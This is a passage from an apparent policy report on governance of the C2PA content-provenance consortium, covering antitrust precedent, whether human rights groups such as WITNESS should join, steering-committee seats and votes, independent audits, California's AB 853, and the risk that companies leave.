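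Companies can normally lobby a legislature together without breaking antitrust law, even for selfish reasons. The Court refused to extend that protection to votes in a private association of companies with money at stake, but it left them free to argue for a standard on its technical merits. The damages covered the harm the private code did in the market by itself, not the harm from governments adopting it.

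*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned an official who misused his position. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler safety code that nearly every state had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel began selling a rival device with a short time delay and won over an important customer.

A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to ASME about devices with a delay. ASME passed the question to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Court held ASME liable, although ASME had gained nothing, because its officials had appeared to speak for it.

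Packing a meeting would be hard at C2PA, where each company has one vote and contributors have none. *Hydrolevel* is more relevant, because employees of competing companies help run the conformance programme. If one of them used that position to keep a rival's camera off the list of certified products, C2PA could be liable as well as the employer. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but the risk gives C2PA a good reason to require officials to step aside when a competitor applies.

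These cases offer less help to the public, because both plaintiffs were companies that had lost sales to a competitor. A photographer whose manifest disappears, or a source whom a manifest exposes, hasn't suffered that kind of harm. It also isn't normally illegal for three steering members, each deciding for itself, to vote against a duty that would cost them money.

### Whether a civil society group should join

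By taking part in C2PA from its start in 2021, WITNESS was able to help write the guiding principles, which cover privacy and possible misuse. It found them useful in later arguments because it could cite a text that the companies had already endorsed instead of reopening a debate about values.

WITNESS also campaigned for a task force on threats and harms, which it now co-chairs. The task force's assessment lists 38 possible harms, from loss of access to important services to physical danger. WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok to inform the assessment. But in 2025 WITNESS still thought it was too early to tell whether C2PA would put the recommended safeguards ahead of commercial pressure.

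WITNESS attributes its influence to arriving early, knowing the subject and having enough money to take part, though less than it needed. It doesn't attribute any of that influence to winning a formal vote. It is one of 48 paying members, so it has about 2% of the votes in a working group that all of them join. It has no vote on the steering committee.

A group that joins now would arrive after the principles were written and the main technical choices were made. For the 15-person human rights group in the earlier example, general membership with a vote would cost about $85,000 a year, including $75,000 for half an engineer's time. C2PA (2025) mentions a cheaper tier for non-profits but doesn't give its price, so the group should ask. Contributors don't pay the fees but may be excluded from some working groups.

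Both kinds of members accept the limits on disclosure. They also lend C2PA their reputation, because the agreement lets C2PA use their names and logos to identify them as members. WITNESS warns that companies could cite non-binding guidance to suggest that they have dealt with human rights concerns when they haven't. Companies could cite a human rights group's membership in the same way.

Outsiders keep their freedom to publish, and they can get the specification changed, as the security researchers did. But they see drafts late, and C2PA does not have to respond to them. They are most effective when they raise problems they can demonstrate on finished products.

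Members can still criticize a consortium publicly. WITNESS published its report on surveillance risks while it was a general member and, according to Techdirt, was apparently also involved in the EU's code of practice. For a group with enough staff, combining membership with outside advocacy is probably the most effective approach. The group can learn in the working group which safeguards are technically possible, then ask legislators to require them, as long as it doesn't reveal unpublished material.

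The smaller group should start as a contributor with one specific aim, such as requiring camera apps to offer a setting that leaves out location. It should pay for a vote only if the working group that matters is closed to contributors, or if a close vote is coming. It should decide in advance when to leave. If the setting is still only a recommendation after 18 months, the same engineer could instead test apps and show regulators the results. Access Now left the Partnership on AI for a similar reason.

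If the group can't spare half an engineer, it should stay outside and support one that can.

### Seats and votes

A reserved seat would give public-interest groups a say in final approval, but a few seats would not be enough to overrule the platforms. Adding three members would bring C2PA's steering committee to 14, and a text would need 11 yes votes. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok could still block it together. Adding five instead would bring the committee to 16 and the threshold to 12, so the other 12 members could pass a duty to keep manifests if they all agreed.

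Funding a half-time engineer at each of the five groups would cost $375,000 a year. Each current steering member's share would be about $34,000, which would nearly double its fees. Public money would make the groups more independent. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in European standards work. These organisations can comment on drafts at CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, but national standards bodies cast the votes. The EU's funding shows that governments are willing to pay for participation, but it is weaker evidence of what a vote would achieve.

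Publishing votes would take almost no effort, and the CA/Browser Forum already does it. At C2PA, the chair can settle most matters by consensus, so formal votes alone would reveal little. Members would also have to publish sustained objections and the chair's reasons for overruling them. Companies might then do more of their bargaining in private, but they would at least have to defend the result.

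ANSI, which accredits American standards developers, already offers a model for capping each sector's share of seats. It has traditionally expected no single interest to hold a majority on a committee, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. Platform and AI companies hold seven of the 11 seats on C2PA's steering committee. If they kept all seven, C2PA would have to add three seats for other sectors to avoid a majority, or ten to meet the one-third limit.

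A cap does more to stop a sector from passing rules than from blocking them. In a committee of 14, the four platform owners could still block a text. In a committee of 21, blocking would take six votes, so they would need two allies. Someone would also have to assign each company to a category, because companies left to choose for themselves would pick one with a free seat. Microsoft, for example, makes AI systems, owns a social network and sells editing software.

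### Audits and legal duties

Independent audits would help even if voting in the consortia didn't change. Fábrega and colleagues reviewed 43 bills and laws on marking AI content, only seven of them enacted, and found notable gaps between policy and what the technology can do. They suggest that government action could make it easier to test marking tools independently.

Testing platforms is cheap. If each of the 600 uploads in the earlier example took ten minutes, a round would take 100 hours and cost about $7,500 at the engineer's rate. Four rounds a year would cost about $30,000. Auditing cameras and signing software would cost far more, because someone has to examine code and hardware. Certificate issuers on the web pay for their own audits, but the same rule could shut out small app developers, so C2PA would need to subsidise them or limit full audits to products with many users.

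WITNESS has proposed a body that could also deal with products that follow the specification but cause harm, and could recommend measures such as revoking a certificate. The body would be independent of C2PA, certificate issuers and the companies whose products it judged. It would have a public charter and members from different parts of the world. C2PA would have to build the body's findings into the conformance programme. In June 2025 the idea was still at an early stage, and WITNESS did not give a budget.

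A legal duty on platforms is the strongest of these remedies, because a consortium cannot vote to waive it. AB 853 is the best example so far, but nobody can judge its effect until it applies in 2027. A legislature can make mistakes that engineers would have caught, such as requiring platforms to preserve a signature that exposes its owner. The legislature should write the duty in its own words and use the consortium's specification only for the file format. It should require platforms to keep the provenance record or link to it, unless the uploader objects, and fund tests of whether they comply.

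### If companies leave

The usual objection to all these remedies is that companies can leave, as the browser makers did when they founded WHATWG, and that a well-balanced committee would achieve little if nobody used its standard.

Companies' threat to leave is strongest against changes to seats and votes, but they sometimes accept less power in order to stay. In 2022 the EU let only national standards bodies make key decisions on standards the Commission requests, which took votes away from companies at the telecoms body ETSI. Large companies remained members, partly because European regulators would still rely on ETSI's work. C2PA's members have a similar reason to stay if laws rely on Content Credentials.

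Publishing votes and running cheap outside tests are less likely to drive anyone away. A company would find it awkward to resign over the publication of its votes, and it can't stop a newsroom from uploading test images.

Leaving C2PA wouldn't release a platform from AB 853 either, but the statute protects only data that follows "widely adopted" specifications. If the largest platforms and AI companies abandoned C2PA together, they could argue that its specification no longer qualified and that they had nothing left to preserve. They would then need another way to mark AI output in Europe and California, and an agreement among competitors to abandon a standard would invite antitrust scrutiny. California could close this loophole by letting a state agency list the specifications that platforms must support.
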